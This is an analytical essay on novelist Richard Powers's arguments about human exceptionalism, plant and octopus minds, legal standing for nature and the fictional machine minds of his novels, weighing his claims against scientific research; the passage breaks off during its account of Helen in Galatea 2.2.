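# Richard Powers on consciousness and non-human minds: trees, octopuses and machines

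## Powers's case against human exceptionalism

Richard Powers (born 1957) is an American novelist who worked as a computer programmer before he published his first book in 1985. He has written fourteen novels, on subjects including genetics, music and artificial intelligence. *The Overstory* (2018), in which a group of Americans try to save old forests from loggers, won the 2019 Pulitzer Prize for Fiction, according to his website.

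In that novel, the two that followed it (*Bewilderment* and *Playground*) and many interviews, Powers argues against human exceptionalism, the belief that humans differ in kind from all other life, owe it nothing and are the only source of meaning. He does not always stress the same part of this belief. Morrow and Powers (2018), in *An Interview with Richard Powers*, discuss it as the idea that only people have agency, purpose, memory, community or a flexible response to change. Six years later, in *Richard Powers on Catching Up with the Unconscious*, Powers told Mitzi Rapkin that his last three novels question the idea that everything else, including "non-human inventions", exists to further the human project. Either idea can be held without the other, since someone could accept that trees have memory and still treat them as lumber, or believe that only humans have minds and still think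 it wrong to fell an ancient forest. Evidence about the abilities of plants and animals therefore bears on only part of what Powers opposes.

### Words for minds

Consciousness and sentience are different, though people often use the words interchangeably. Consciousness means having any experience at all, so that there is something it is like to be the creature or system. Sentience is the narrower capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. A creature that saw colours and heard sounds but found none of them pleasant or unpleasant would be conscious but not sentient.

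Intelligence is the ability to solve problems and adapt behaviour to goals, and it may exist without any experience. A chess program finds winning moves, but there is no need to suppose that losing hurts it. Experience can also occur with little intelligence, as in a newborn baby with colic, who suffers but can solve almost no problems. Agency means acting on the world in pursuit of ends. A chess program that only recommends moves to a human player has intelligence but hardly any agency. A bacterium that swims towards sugar has minimal agency, which by itself is no reason to credit it with experience. Anthropomorphism means describing non-human things in terms taken from human mental life, such as saying that the bacterium "longs for" the sugar rather than that it swims towards it.

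These things may be less distinct in nature than in a dictionary. In the Atmos interview *Michael Pollan*, the journalist suggests that consciousness may begin not with thought but with feelings such as hunger, cold and itch, which arise in the upper brainstem. He goes further in Michigan Public's *Michael Pollan says AI may 'think' — but it will never be conscious* (2026), arguing that real thought depends on feeling, and feeling on having a body that can be hurt. If he is right, the indifferent creature in the example above could not exist. The distinctions are still worth keeping, because showing that an organism solves problems does not prove that it feels anything.

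Powers uses the vocabulary of consciousness loosely. By "plant consciousness", or sometimes "tree consciousness", he means a change in human awareness, in which people come to take plants seriously as agents and as central characters in the human story. His primary claim is not that plants have experiences, as readers who take the phrase literally would assume.

### From Stanford to the redwoods

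Powers came to his present view late. He was in his mid-fifties and teaching at Stanford when a medical scare set him thinking about death. In *Kinship, Community, and Consciousness*, he told Emmanuel Vaughan-Lee about a dinner party in Palo Alto where ageing professors were trading stories about their mortality. Guests from the technology industry advised everyone to hold on a little longer, saying that technology would cure all the design flaws of biology, including death, within a few years. Powers was not sure he could accept that future. He began taking longer and longer walks in the Santa Cruz Mountains above the town.

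Redwoods cover the mountains above Silicon Valley, most of them only about a hundred years old and already enormous. One day Powers found one that loggers had missed. He estimated that it was 1,500 years old, and it was as wide as a good-sized house and as tall as a football field is long. He realised that trees of that size had once covered the whole range, and that people had cut them down to build San Francisco, Palo Alto and the railroad that made money for Leland Stanford, the founder of Stanford University. He concluded that Silicon Valley was there because of the redwoods.

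An account of the Valley that includes only inventors and investors leaves out the timber it was built from, and that omission struck Powers. The historical argument is a little hasty, since builders might have found their timber elsewhere. Powers described the encounter to Charlotte Wyatt, in *No Separate Thing Called Nature*, as a "Road to Damascus" moment. He went on to read more than 120 books about trees.

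He has also called it a religious conversion. In Gulf News' *‘We’re alienated from everything else alive’*, a 2018 interview, he explained that he meant being bound back into a system of meaning that does not begin and end with humans. He had written about the environment before, but in a way he now found too human-centred. He had come to think that forests are not "our resources" at all, whereas ordinary environmentalism is about managing our resources better.

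When Vaughan-Lee raised the word "religious", Powers answered "minus the deity" and said that the best name for his new faith was probably animism, the outlook, common in many traditional cultures, in which trees, animals and places are living persons or powers with whom people have dealings. Powers keeps the living agents but drops the spirits. The vital force he believes in is DNA, the self-replicating molecule that has gone through millions of variations and is, in his phrase, "animating the planet". He also finds a teleology there, a direction or purpose, which goes beyond the biology. A root grows towards water, and it is reasonable to call water the root's end. But natural selection as a whole has no such end in the standard account, in which variants that copy themselves better simply become more common. Evidence can settle whether individual organisms have purposes, but Powers believes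 on faith that life in general has one.

Powers adds that small children are animists until adults train them out of it. He may well be right, but children also think that the moon follows the car, so their belief in animism doesn't show that it is true.

### The argument and its weak points

Powers has not set out his case as a formal argument, but he repeats its parts often enough that a reader can assemble one. He holds that human life depends on other living things, and that the belief that humans stand apart from them is recent and the product of a particular culture. In his account, scientists strengthened that belief by forbidding themselves to compare animals with people, and novelists did so by no longer writing about the conflict between people and nature. He concludes that stories must include non-human agents again.

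In Flaunt's *Richard Powers*, a 2024 magazine profile, Powers points out that humans depend on other living things, which create the atmosphere, circulate and purify the water, and are the food supply. He told Vaughan-Lee that this dependence extends inside the body, because every complex cell descends from a merger in which one simple cell took in another without digesting it. Even the fuel that made modern people feel independent comes from ancient plants, he says, and people are squandering it.

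The biology is sound, and it shows that humans could not survive without other species, but not that those species have minds. People depend on the sun more completely than on any forest, and nobody concludes that the sun has purposes. Nor does a lack of dependence show that a species has no mind. People would breathe and eat as before if gorillas died out, yet the case that gorillas have minds is far stronger than the case for the plankton that make much of the world's oxygen. Dependence is an excellent reason to care for other species, and perhaps to be humble. Powers tells Morrow that non-humans are "intelligent agents", that they want things from each other and from people, and that they deserve legal standing. He needs separate evidence for these claims, and he looks for it mainly in research on how trees signal and share resources.

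Powers dates the belief that humans are separate from other life to around the early nineteenth century, in Western Europe and North America. He says new technologies let people manipulate time and space, which led them to think they no longer belonged to a community of living things. Before that, he says, storytellers almost everywhere assumed that human lives were entangled with other lives. His favourite Western example is Ovid's *Metamorphoses*, in which people turn into trees.

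Many older texts contradict a nineteenth-century date for human exceptionalism. The Book of Genesis gives humans dominion over every living thing. Aristotle wrote in the *Politics* that plants exist for the sake of animals and animals for the sake of people, and Descartes compared animals to machines in 1637. The nineteenth century mostly added steam and coal power, which let people act on an old idea at a new scale. A late date would also not count against the belief, since the germ theory of disease is even more recent and is true. The history does support Powers in one respect. If many societies have lived without a sharp line between people and nature, the line is not a fixed feature of human thought and people can unlearn it.

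Powers also claims that the ecological crisis is a "direct, inevitable consequence" of human separatism. This is harder to accept. The Polynesian settlers of New Zealand hunted the moa, a giant flightless bird, to extinction within a couple of centuries, although Māori tradition counts birds and trees among a person's relations. Hunger and opportunity can lead people to do a good deal of damage even if they don't believe they are separate from nature. A critic in the Sydney Review of Books remarked that *The Overstory* offers no strong theory, for example in political-economic terms. In interviews Powers does blame commodity capitalism and cheap oil, but he tends to treat them as expressions of a mistaken belief. The influence may mostly run the other way, with people coming to believe whatever suits the way they already make a living.

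**The taboo on anthropomorphism.** Students of animal behaviour have long learned not to say that an animal is jealous, grieving or having fun. Powers told the journalist Alex Clark, in an interview also published by AOL as *‘I no longer have to save the world’*, that this rule had the disastrous effect of "abetting human exceptionalism". If scientists can never mention similarities between people and animals, their readers will assume there are none.

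Evie Beaulieu, the elderly oceanographer in *Playground*, thinks much the same. Watching a giant manta ray toy with her air bubbles, she decides to call it playing, and reflects that a healthy safeguard against projection now serves human vanity. Powers himself concedes more. Di Cristofaro (2026), in *See Below the Surface of the Waves*, quotes an interview in which he agreed that science is right to warn against anthropomorphism, because people who load other creatures with "human analogy" cannot take in the full range of meaning outside their own species. He compared his own use of it to homeopathy, a small dose of the poison. Readers see best what looks like them, so the novelist starts with the resemblance and then leads them to what is stranger.

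Di Cristofaro also collects objections to anthropomorphism from critics who study literature and the environment. They argue that it projects human categories onto other creatures, erases what is different about them and hides how little people know. The philosopher Val Plumwood replied that some anthropomorphism is unavoidable, since humans have only human concepts, and that what matters is whether a given description harms the species described.

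An observer can mistakenly see a mind that is absent or miss one that is present. The traditional rule against anthropomorphism guards only against the first mistake. Powers fairly objects when scientists slide from "do not assume that the animal is playing" to "the animal is not playing". They can avoid this by testing whether the manta returns to the bubbles when it has no food to gain, and whether it varies what it does with them. His claim about the wider culture is weaker. During the century when biologists policed their language most strictly, the public had many talking animals, including Bambi and Mickey Mouse, and factory farming grew up over the same period.

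Powers used to teach that stories rely on three kinds of conflict: a person against themselves, people against each other, and people against the rest of the living world. In a 2024 interview with the writer David Perell, transcribed by The Singju Post, he said that the third kind faded from literary fiction between 1851, when Herman Melville published *Moby-Dick*, and 1914, because novelists thought humans had won. It survived in science fiction and fantasy, which literary people then ranked below their own work. Powers complained to Literary Hub that the remaining kind of novel treats meaning as entirely personal and leaves its readers lonelier than before.

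Powers allows that "there are always exceptions", and there are many. Morrow, who was interviewing him, brought up Thomas Hardy and Willa Cather as novelists who make landscape an active character, and most of Cather's novels appeared after 1914. Ernest Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea* came out in 1952 and won a Pulitzer Prize. In *An extract from Playground by Richard Powers*, Powers credits Barbara Kingsolver's *Prodigal Summer*, itself a work of Western literary fiction, with showing him how completely the non-human world had dropped out of such fiction. His dates also vary. He told Wyatt that trees had been in exile from Western literature for two hundred years, a period that would include *Moby-Dick*. His claim is plausible as a description of what creative-writing programmes and prize juries favoured in the 1980s and 1990s, when he was learning his trade, but it is too neat as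 a history of the novel.

Powers's choice of golden age has a further problem, because a story of man against nature already sets the two apart. Di Cristofaro cites the scholar Serpil Oppermann, who says that Melville, Joseph Conrad and Hemingway all wrote of the sea either as a sublime mystery or as a space to conquer and exploit. Reviving that conflict would not by itself restore respect for what lives under the surface. Powers's own recent books also do something rather different from the sea novels he praises.

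Powers's case for bringing nonhuman agents back into accounts of human life has a weaker and a stronger conclusion. The weaker one is that any honest account of human life has to include the organisms that make it possible, and his premises support it well. He advises writers to ask how many "invisible nonhuman actors and agents" a domestic drama requires, and to make them visible. A novelist could follow that advice while believing that trees have no inner life. The stronger conclusion is that these organisms are agents with ends of their own, to whom people owe something. Premises about dependence, the history of an idea and the history of the novel cannot establish this. They remove reasons for refusing to consider it, but whether it is true still has to be investigated.

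### Brothers, gorillas and "A Little More Than Kin"

Powers's most careful attempt to say what people owe other creatures, and why, is the essay "A Little More Than Kin", which Emergence Magazine published. It begins with the evolutionary biologist W. D. Hamilton, who wanted to know how natural selection could ever favour an animal that helps another at its own expense. Hamilton's answer was that a gene for helping can spread if the help goes to relatives who are likely to carry the same gene. The condition, now called Hamilton's rule, is

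r × B > C

where C is what the helper loses in reproduction, B is what the recipient gains, and r is how closely the two are related. To find r, trace the lines of descent that connect them through common ancestors and halve once for each generation crossed. Full brothers connect through two parents, two steps each way round, so r is ¼ + ¼ = ½. Half-brothers share one parent, which gives ¼. First cousins connect through two grandparents, four steps each, which gives 1/16 + 1/16 = ⅛.

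Suppose the helper dies, everyone involved had the same prospects of having children, and each life counts as one unit. Saving two brothers then yields 2 × ½ = 1, which balances the loss. Saving three yields 1.5, so the gene for sacrifice gains. The break-even point is four for half-brothers and eight for first cousins. This is why Hamilton, in a remark Powers quotes, said that in the world of model organisms everyone would give his life for *more than* two brothers, four half-brothers or eight first cousins.

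Powers finds this comical and rather beautiful, and he extends it to other species. All life shares some genes, so he suggests that a geneticist could work out his kinship with a band of eastern gorillas and use Hamilton's formula to tell him how many gorillas he ought to die for. The same could be done for lemurs, leopards, lichens and linden trees, and the thresholds might be "surprisingly, uncomfortably low".

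The break-even numbers would be very low if r, the coefficient of relatedness, were the share of DNA that two species have in common. Human and gorilla DNA match at roughly 98 per cent of positions, so r would be 0.98 and two gorillas would be worth a human life. A botanist in *The Overstory* says that people and trees share a quarter of their genes. With r at ¼, the break-even point is four trees, the same as for half-brothers.

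Something has gone wrong, and it is the meaning of r. Relatedness in Hamilton's rule measures how much *more* likely the recipient is to carry the gene than an average member of the population. One way to write it, for a helper who carries two copies, is

r = (x − p) / (1 − p)

where p is the gene's frequency in the population and x is its expected frequency in the recipient. Take a gene that makes up 60 per cent of the copies in circulation. A full brother has half his copies by shared descent and draws the other half from the general pool, so x = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. He and the helper match at 80 per cent, but r = (0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.5, the textbook figure. For a random stranger x is 0.6 and r is zero, in spite of all they share. The reason is that a gene spreads only by doing better than its rivals. Help that goes equally to carriers and non-carriers leaves the proportions where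 they were, and a gene that everybody already has cannot become more common.

Hamilton's rule therefore does not count raw shared DNA, and gorillas have even less place in it than human strangers do. A gorilla's young never join the human breeding population, so saving them cannot raise the frequency of any gene within it. As Hamilton used it, the rule gives no way to weigh gorilla lives against human lives. Richard Dawkins addressed the human version of this mistake in a 1979 article on misunderstandings of kin selection. In that version, evolution should make everyone kind to everyone because all humans share nearly all their genes.

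How much this weakens Powers's argument depends on how seriously he meant the idea. His tone is playful, and in the next paragraph he gives the idea up, writing that simple genetic kinship "will never provide anyone's ultimate math" for tying one life to another. He observes that nobody ever got Hutus and Tutsis to lay down their arms by appealing to their shared genes. When he first came across Hamilton's rule, he wondered which two of his four siblings he would die for. Yet people die for spouses, in-laws, their town and strangers. An activist who climbs a redwood to stop the loggers offers her life for the tree's, though the two are too distantly related for a genetic calculation to justify it.

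Over the course of the essay, Powers shifts the basis of kinship from descent to common cause. "Kinship is the recognition of shared fate and intersecting purposes", he writes, and shared ancestry is neither necessary nor enough. He considers two explanations of how people became capable of this recognition. It may be a misfire, in which the instinct to protect relatives attaches to the wrong objects, or an exaptation, a trait that now has a use evolution did not select it for. Powers hopes it is an exaptation. He doubts that natural selection alone could produce a creature willing to sacrifice itself for an ecosystem, and he assigns that role to culture, above all to stories, which train people to see their own fortunes in someone else's.

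This is a better foundation than the gorilla arithmetic, but Powers does not dwell on one consequence. The astonishing creature in the essay is the human being, who will die for a tree, which no redwood would do for a human. He has kept a large difference in ability between humans and other life, while denying that it gives humans any right to the rest of the planet. That position is coherent and arguably stronger than the claim he made to Morrow, because it would hold even if trees turned out to have no real purposes or memories.

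Common cause also has problems as a basis for kinship. Powers notes that people widen their circle of kin when something outside threatens them, and imagines monsters from a moon of Saturn uniting humanity with all other life on Earth. But in the actual emergency, the danger comes from within the family. Shared fate is also not enough to make things kin, since passengers share the fate of their aeroplane without being its kin. Powers's definition also requires intersecting purposes, so these must be what distinguishes a forest from an aeroplane, and a forest can meet that requirement only if it has purposes.

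## Minds in trees and sea animals

Readers of Powers often treat three claims about trees as one: that they signal to each other and respond, that they are agents, and that they are conscious. Each claim needs different evidence. A smoke alarm signals and a sprinkler responds, but neither is an agent with goals of its own, and a bacterium can have goals without being conscious.

Speaking for himself, Powers told Vaughan-Lee that a tree under attack releases chemicals that lead its neighbours to make insecticides in advance, so that the trees are "sharing a vast immune system". He is almost as plain about agency, and describes the living world as full of creatures whose desires differ from those of people. In an interview reproduced in the blog post *Richard Powers and the third kind of story* (2018), he says that people will go on fearing death until they find it "exciting and fun and ecstatic"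 to think that everything else has agency. Here he gives a reason to want to believe in that agency, but no evidence that it exists.

He stops short of saying that trees have experiences, although his word "desires" suggests that they do. In The Nation's *Richard Powers on the Standing of Trees*, he calls *The Overstory* an experiment in granting "subjectivity to the nonhuman", but a novelist can do that without believing that the nonhuman has any. His characters go further. Mimi Ma, an engineer, leans against a pine and hears it speak, and Olivia Vandergriff, a student, believes that the redwoods have summoned her.

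Plant consciousness, the change in human awareness that Powers hopes for, comes from paying attention to plants. He told The Nation that it means recognising that humans belong to an enduring living system, in which a bristlecone pine can live for 5,000 years, and that it makes people less anxious about dying. He told Vaughan-Lee that this change is a "necessary and sufficient precondition" for everything that follows, and that society will tip once about 3.5 per cent of people are committed to it. The figure seems to come from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, who counted participants in campaigns against governments, not people who had come to see the world differently. *The Overstory* itself gives a reason for doubt, because Ray Brinkman, a lawyer, and his wife Dorothy undergo this conversion after reading a book about trees, and respond by no longer mowing their lawn.

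### The forest plot and the science behind it

*The Overstory* follows nine Americans whose lives are changed by trees. Olivia's heart stops after an electric shock, and when she revives, she senses presences guiding her to California. She and an artist, Nicholas Hoel, live for a year high in an ancient redwood called Mimas, until loggers force them out and cut it down. They then turn to sabotage with three others. An explosion at a logging camp kills Olivia, and two decades later one of the group, by then a psychology professor, goes to prison.

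Patricia Westerford, a botanist with a hearing impairment who stands apart from the activists, writes the book that converts the Brinkmans. Early in her career she publishes evidence that trees communicate. Her colleagues ridicule her and she loses her post, but years later other researchers confirm her findings. By then she claims that trees "feed their young" and "warn kin".

Westerford's career resembles that of Suzanne Simard, a Canadian forest ecologist, but Powers points out that research on airborne signals came before Simard's. The claim that plants respond to one another's chemicals is sound. In 1983 Ian Baldwin and Jack Schultz tore away about 7 per cent of the leaf area of potted poplars. Within 52 hours, both the damaged trees and undamaged poplars sharing their air were making more of the compounds that deter insects. Later field studies of sagebrush found that plants growing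 near clipped neighbours suffered less insect damage.

In Simard's best-known experiment, published in *Nature* in 1997, she and her colleagues planted seedlings of paper birch, Douglas fir and western red cedar together in British Columbia. Birch and fir can share the same root fungi, whose threads may link one tree to another. Cedar associates with a different kind, so it served as a comparison. The researchers gave the birch and the fir carbon dioxide containing different carbon isotopes, and later measured how much of each had moved to the other species. Carbon had moved in both directions, but the fir had a net gain that averaged 6 per cent of the isotope taken up through photosynthesis. Shading the fir affected how much it gained. The cedars absorbed only small amounts, which suggested that most of the carbon had travelled through the fungi.

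Powers says the thought that a birch and a fir might share resources "really blows away" the idea that in nature it is every species for itself. The experiment doesn't show that much, because carbon may simply move passively from a plant with plenty of sugar to one with little, or the fungus may be moving it for its own benefit. The small amount of carbon that reached the cedars had presumably gone through the soil, so some of the carbon that reached the fir may have done so too.

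In 2023 Justine Karst, Melanie Jones and Jason Hoeksema reviewed the field evidence on fungal networks in forests. Jones had been one of Simard's co-authors in 1997. They judged that there was too little support for the popular claims that such networks are widespread and that resources passing through them help seedlings grow. They found no peer-reviewed field evidence for a third claim, that mature trees favour their own offspring with food and warnings. They also found that unsupported statements about the networks had doubled in the scientific literature over 25 years. Simard and two colleagues published a reply in 2025 defending the research. Defenders can point to a 2016 Swiss study that found carbon from 40-metre-tall spruces in the fine roots of neighbouring beech, pine and larch. This shows that carbon passes between grown trees, but whether it benefits the recipients is still unsettled.

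Evolutionary theory also gives reason to doubt that trees warn each other. Thomas Scott, Toby Kiers and Stuart West modelled how such warnings would evolve in 2025 and found that natural selection would rarely favour them, because a plant that warns its neighbours helps its competitors, even when they are its relatives. Selection would more often favour a plant that hid an attack or faked one. Under the model, two other explanations for the experiments are more likely. Neighbours may pick up a cue that the injured plant cannot suppress, or the fungi may monitor their hosts and signal the attack to other plants.

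Trees are still agents in a modest sense. They direct their roots towards water and defend their leaves, adjusting both responses to circumstances. But the evidence does not support the picture most readers take from Westerford, of the forest as a caring family.

### Could a tree be conscious?

Lincoln Taiz and seven colleagues argued against plant consciousness in a 2019 paper, *Plants Neither Possess nor Require Consciousness*. They relied on a survey of animal brains and behaviour by Todd Feinberg and Jon Mallatt, who had looked for the level of complexity at which experience appears. Only vertebrates, arthropods (such as insects and crabs) and cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish) met Feinberg and Mallatt's criteria. Plants have no neurons, let alone brains, so Taiz and his colleagues put the likelihood that plants are conscious at "effectively nil".

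Anthony Trewavas, Paco Calvo and others replied that criteria taken from animals are bound to exclude plants. They argued that plants have electrical signals and behave flexibly without a brain. Defenders of plant minds also cite experiments in which anaesthetics stopped a Venus flytrap from closing. Their opponents answer that anaesthetics disturb cell membranes in many kinds of organisms, so the flytrap's failure to close doesn't show that it lost awareness. Amanda Gefter's article in Nautilus' *Earth* is subtitled "Your brain is not the root of cognition", a claim that is much easier to defend than the claim that experience doesn't require a brain.

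Trewavas and Calvo are right that a survey of animals cannot settle what is possible in other kinds of life. But they need a finding that is more likely if plants feel than if they don't, and they have not yet produced one. One recent candidate, a 2025 study by a team that included the ecologist Monica Gagliano, is weak. It reported that the electrical activity of spruces in the Dolomites had synchronised hours before a partial solar eclipse, as if the trees expected it. The team had monitored three living trees and five stumps, for a single eclipse. Ariel Novoplansky and Hezi Yizhaq replied in 2026 that the eclipse had dimmed the light less than passing clouds do, and that a thunderstorm was a more likely cause. "Effectively nil" may be too confident, but the burden of proof lies with those who think that trees feel.

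### Does nature speak?

*The Earth's Intentions*, an essay in the online journal nonsite, argues against the idea that nature has a language people could learn. According to the essay, Powers confuses an exchange of chemicals with an exchange of information, and imagines that the language of trees is purer than human speech because it contains no deceit. In one scene, Mimi smells a pine, and the scent "grips her brain stem" and forces her to remember her dead father, which is closer to mind control than to conversation. Olivia believes she has been promised a good ending, but dies protesting that this is not what she was shown. Either the trees lied, in which case their language is no purer than human speech, or she was hallucinating and nature never spoke.

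The essay also objects on political grounds that listening to trees replaces the slow work of persuading people, and that the loggers, whose jobs are at stake, appear mainly as nameless "hard hats".

The point about information is the weakest. In the technical sense, one event carries information about another if it makes the other easier to predict, so a chemical that torn leaves release carries information about the damage. But information in this sense need not mean anything, so there may be no message to translate. On Olivia, the best answer is that Powers put the contradiction there himself. On this reading, the voices are what desperate people imagine they hear in a forest. In Brazil, Westerford finds a tree shaped like a woman, in which local rubber tappers see the Virgin Mary, and the narrator explains pareidolia, the human tendency to find faces and figures in things. This reading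 would also fit Powers's use of human likeness as bait.

That works for Olivia, but less well for the opening and the end of the novel, where the trees address Mimi without irony and the reader is promised machines that will translate "the language of green things". It doesn't work for the loggers at all. And if Scott and his colleagues are right about faked alarms, the picture of a natural world free of deceit is also biologically inaccurate.

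### Evie Beaulieu's sea

Powers portrayed animals as both familiar and strange long before *Playground*. *The Echo Maker* (2006), about a man whose brain injury convinces him that his sister is an impostor, opens with sandhill cranes gathering in Nebraska. The New York Review of Books quotes Powers describing the cranes as "familiar and yet the most foreign thing".

The sea suited this double view better than the forest did. Powers has said he could not write an underwater *Overstory*, and Di Cristofaro suggests this is because people live among trees but rarely meet sea creatures. Evie plays hide-and-seek with octopuses, according to NHPR's *Pulitzer Prize-winner Richard Powers plunges deep into the ocean in 'Playground'* (2024). She also helps rid a grey whale of parasites, and a year later it finds her again and, she believes, asks for more help. Nobody in the novel translates for these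 animals, and Evie, whose chapters turn out to be written by a machine, often admits that she does not understand them.

She meets the manta ray near a cleaning station, a spot on the reef where shrimp and small fish called wrasses pick parasites off larger animals. The manta, which she calls the Loner, keeps circling back so that the bubbles from her breathing tickle its belly. Returning repeatedly for no food is fair evidence of play, but mantas go to cleaning stations to have their skin cleaned, and the bubbles might relieve an itch. In that case the manta might well enjoy them, but it would be scratching rather than playing. In 2016 Csilla Ari and Dominic D'Agostino reported that two real mantas in captivity blew bubbles and made unusual repeated movements in front of a mirror. They took this as a possible sign of self-awareness, but other researchers dispute that interpretation.

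In another scene Evie watches a giant cuttlefish outside its den. It runs through colours and poses that biologists had thought were only for rivals and mates, yet it takes no notice of her, and she decides that it is "putting on a play". Powers told Ciabattari that a passage by the philosopher and diver Peter Godfrey-Smith had inspired one of the book's central scenes. He did not say which, but it was very probably this one. Godfrey-Smith's *Other Minds* (2016) describes several cuttlefish. The one in *Two Meetings and a Departure*, an extract published by FSG Work in Progress, comes forward to look at him. A later passage called "Symphony" is a better match, because its cuttlefish produces its colours with no apparent audience.

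Powers likes to ask how an animal can "see with its skin". Desmond Ramirez and Todd Oakley found part of the answer in 2015, when they showed that patches of skin taken from an octopus still changed colour when light fell on them. The detached skin responded to light as a leaf does, presumably without seeing anything, so the case for octopus minds has to rest on other evidence.

### The evidence for octopuses

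A common octopus has about 500 million neurons, roughly seven times as many as a mouse. About two thirds of them are in the arms. According to Nautilus' *What It Feels Like to Be an Octopus*, the rest are in lobes behind the eyes and around the oesophagus. Octopuses and humans have evolved separately for almost 600 million years. Their last common ancestor was probably something like a small worm, so octopuses developed their large nervous systems independently.

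Neither having many neurons nor flinching proves that an animal feels anything. Animals can detect damage and pull away by reflex, which biologists call nociception, without suffering. In 2021 the neurobiologist Robyn Crook tested whether octopuses do more than this. She let each octopus choose between chambers with different markings, then injected dilute acetic acid into one arm and confined the animal to the chamber it had preferred. Afterwards it avoided that chamber, while octopuses injected with salt water did not change their preference. Crook then gave some of the injured octopuses a local anaesthetic in a particular chamber, and they came to prefer that chamber, but uninjured octopuses given the anaesthetic did not. The injured animals also scraped at the injection site with their beaks. Crook recorded prolonged activity in the nerves running from the arm towards the brain, and the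 anaesthetic stopped this activity.

A reflex in the arm cannot explain why an octopus later avoids a room. The animal must have remembered the place as bad and the relief as good. Researchers accept the same pattern in rats as evidence that pain is unpleasant and does not merely trigger movement. A sceptic can still argue that the octopus learned without feeling anything, but the same argument would apply to rats.

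The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which a group of scientists and philosophers launched in April 2024, reflects this kind of evidence. It states that there is strong scientific support for consciousness in non-human mammals and birds, and "at least a realistic possibility" of it in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including octopuses and insects. It calls it irresponsible to ignore that possibility in decisions that affect the animal. The declaration covers mantas such as the Loner, because they are fish, but does not mention plants.

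### Play and what it proves

Powers was 21 when he read *Homo Ludens* (1938), in which the Dutch historian Johan Huizinga argued that play is older than culture. He told Alex Clark of *The Guardian* that the idea shocked him until he realised that animals play. In his view, this makes play hundreds of millions of years older than civilisation and "the engine of evolution". He also took from Huizinga the "magic circle", the space that players mark off and in which special rules apply. Evie sees the cleaning station as similar to one, because small fish swim unharmed into the jaws of predators. She also notices cheating and retaliation there. Real cleaner wrasses do sometimes cheat by biting off mucus instead of parasites, and their clients chase them for it.

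Huizinga is right that play is older than human culture, since animals didn't need people to teach them to play. Powers's "engine of evolution" is a metaphor. Evolution is open-ended, as play is, but it has no player, so this resemblance to play isn't enough to show that something has a mind.

Individual animals are a better test. The psychologist Gordon Burghardt counts behaviour as play if it has no full practical function at the time, is voluntary or rewarding for its own sake, differs from the serious version, recurs without being rigid, and occurs when the animal is not under stress. Some octopuses meet these criteria. In 1999 Jennifer Mather and Roland Anderson described giving floating pill bottles to eight giant Pacific octopuses. Two repeatedly shot jets of water at the bottle, which the tank's current then brought back. In 2006 a team led by Michael Kuba gave Lego to 14 common octopuses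 and saw play-like behaviour in nine, mostly after several days, once they had finished exploring it. Hunger did not significantly affect this behaviour.

Bumblebees also roll small balls for no reward, so either play is weaker evidence of a mind than Evie assumes or minds are more widespread than most people think. An observer can see that an animal repeats an action, but calling the action "rewarding" means inferring that the animal enjoys it, and some comparative psychologists think that simple learning could account for the octopus results. Crook's experiment is stronger evidence because she could add and remove the supposed feeling and watch the choices change. Nobody has yet run a comparable test for enjoyment in play.

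### Persons in court

Powers told The Nation that the history of civilisation is partly the story of "who gets to be a person", and asked, "Why stop with 23 chromosomes?" Humans have 23 pairs, as do olive trees. He said companies are already persons in law, and asked why nobody should be able to sue on behalf of a river or a stand of trees.

He took the idea from "Should Trees Have Standing?", a 1972 article by the law professor Christopher Stone that Ray Brinkman reads in *The Overstory*. Standing is the right to bring a case. For Stone, something holds legal rights in the full sense if legal action can begin in its name, if the court considers harm to *it*, and if the remedy benefits *it*. Suppose a factory poisons a stream. Ordinarily, a farmer downstream can sue for his own losses, and may take the money and leave the stream as it is. If the stream has standing, a guardian sues for the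 damage to the stream, and the money pays for cleaning it up.

None of this requires the stream to feel anything. Infants, universities and companies cannot plead their own cases either, so lawyers speak for them, and judges do not ask whether a company is conscious. In 2014 New Zealand made Te Urewera, a large forested area, a legal person with a board to act for it, without having to settle any question about plant minds. Even the nonsite essay ends near this position, describing trees as beings that deserve a representative because they will never speak for themselves.

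The comparison with companies proves less than Powers wants, though. Lawmakers made companies legal persons for the convenience of the people who own them and trade with them, not out of fellow feeling, and the change has a different history from the freeing of slaves or votes for women. The comparison shows that the law can treat a forest as a person, but not that it should. A guardian also has to know what is good for the forest, which is harder than knowing what is good for a shareholder. Stone thought the needs of natural objects were often obvious, as when a lawn needs water, but some pine forests depend on regular small fires, which a well-meaning guardian might spend years putting out.

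Courts can also reject a legal claim made on behalf of an animal that almost certainly has a mind. In 2022 New York's highest court ruled five to two that Happy, an elephant in the Bronx Zoo who had once recognised herself in a mirror, was not a person entitled to challenge her confinement.

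## Computer minds in the novels

Unlike Happy the elephant, who could not tell a judge what captivity was like for her, the computers in Powers's novels talk fluently. But they learned to talk from people, so what they say is poor evidence of an inner life. Powers also invented Helen in *Galatea 2.2* (1995), the learning programs in *The Overstory* and Profunda in *Playground*, so they cannot show what real computers do. They are useful as thought experiments about what to believe if a machine behaved as they do.

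### Helen's education

The narrator of *Galatea 2.2* is a novelist called Richard Powers, who has written the same books as the author. The scholar N. Katherine Hayles calls him Rick to keep the two apart. Rick's long relationship with a woman called C. has ended, he cannot start another novel, and he has a year's post at a science centre in the Midwest. There he meets Philip Lentz, who uses computers to model the brain. Lentz bets his colleagues that within ten months he can build a machine that will pass a master's exam in English literature. Rosu (2002) explains in *Parody as Cultural Memory in Richard Powers's Galatea 2.2* that the machine will compete with a real student, and the scientists who bet against Lentz must work out which answer is the machine's. This is a version of the Turing test, in which a judge who sees only written replies tries to tell a computer from a person.

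Lentz's machine is a neural network, a web of simple units joined by connections of different strengths. Each unit adds up the signals that reach it, giving more weight to those from strong connections, and fires if the total passes a threshold. The network learns to read without being given rules. It produces an answer, the trainer corrects it, and the connections change so that the next answer is closer. Powers knew the research, and an early version in the novel has three hundred simulated cells and learns to read aloud, much like NETtalk, a real network of about that size that learned to pronounce English text in the 1980s.

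Helen is the eighth version. Rick reads to her, asks her to paraphrase, and corrects her mistakes. He thinks that to understand one line of Tennyson about an eagle that "clasps the crag with crooked hands", she would need to know about mountains, flight and loneliness, and that eagles have no hands. She asks him what "Sing no sad songs for me" means, and after he has explained the poem at length, it turns out she wanted to know how a person sings. Later he gives her six hundred books on CD-ROM, and Lentz adds a camera. When she asks for a name and a sex, Rick makes her a girl and calls her Helen.

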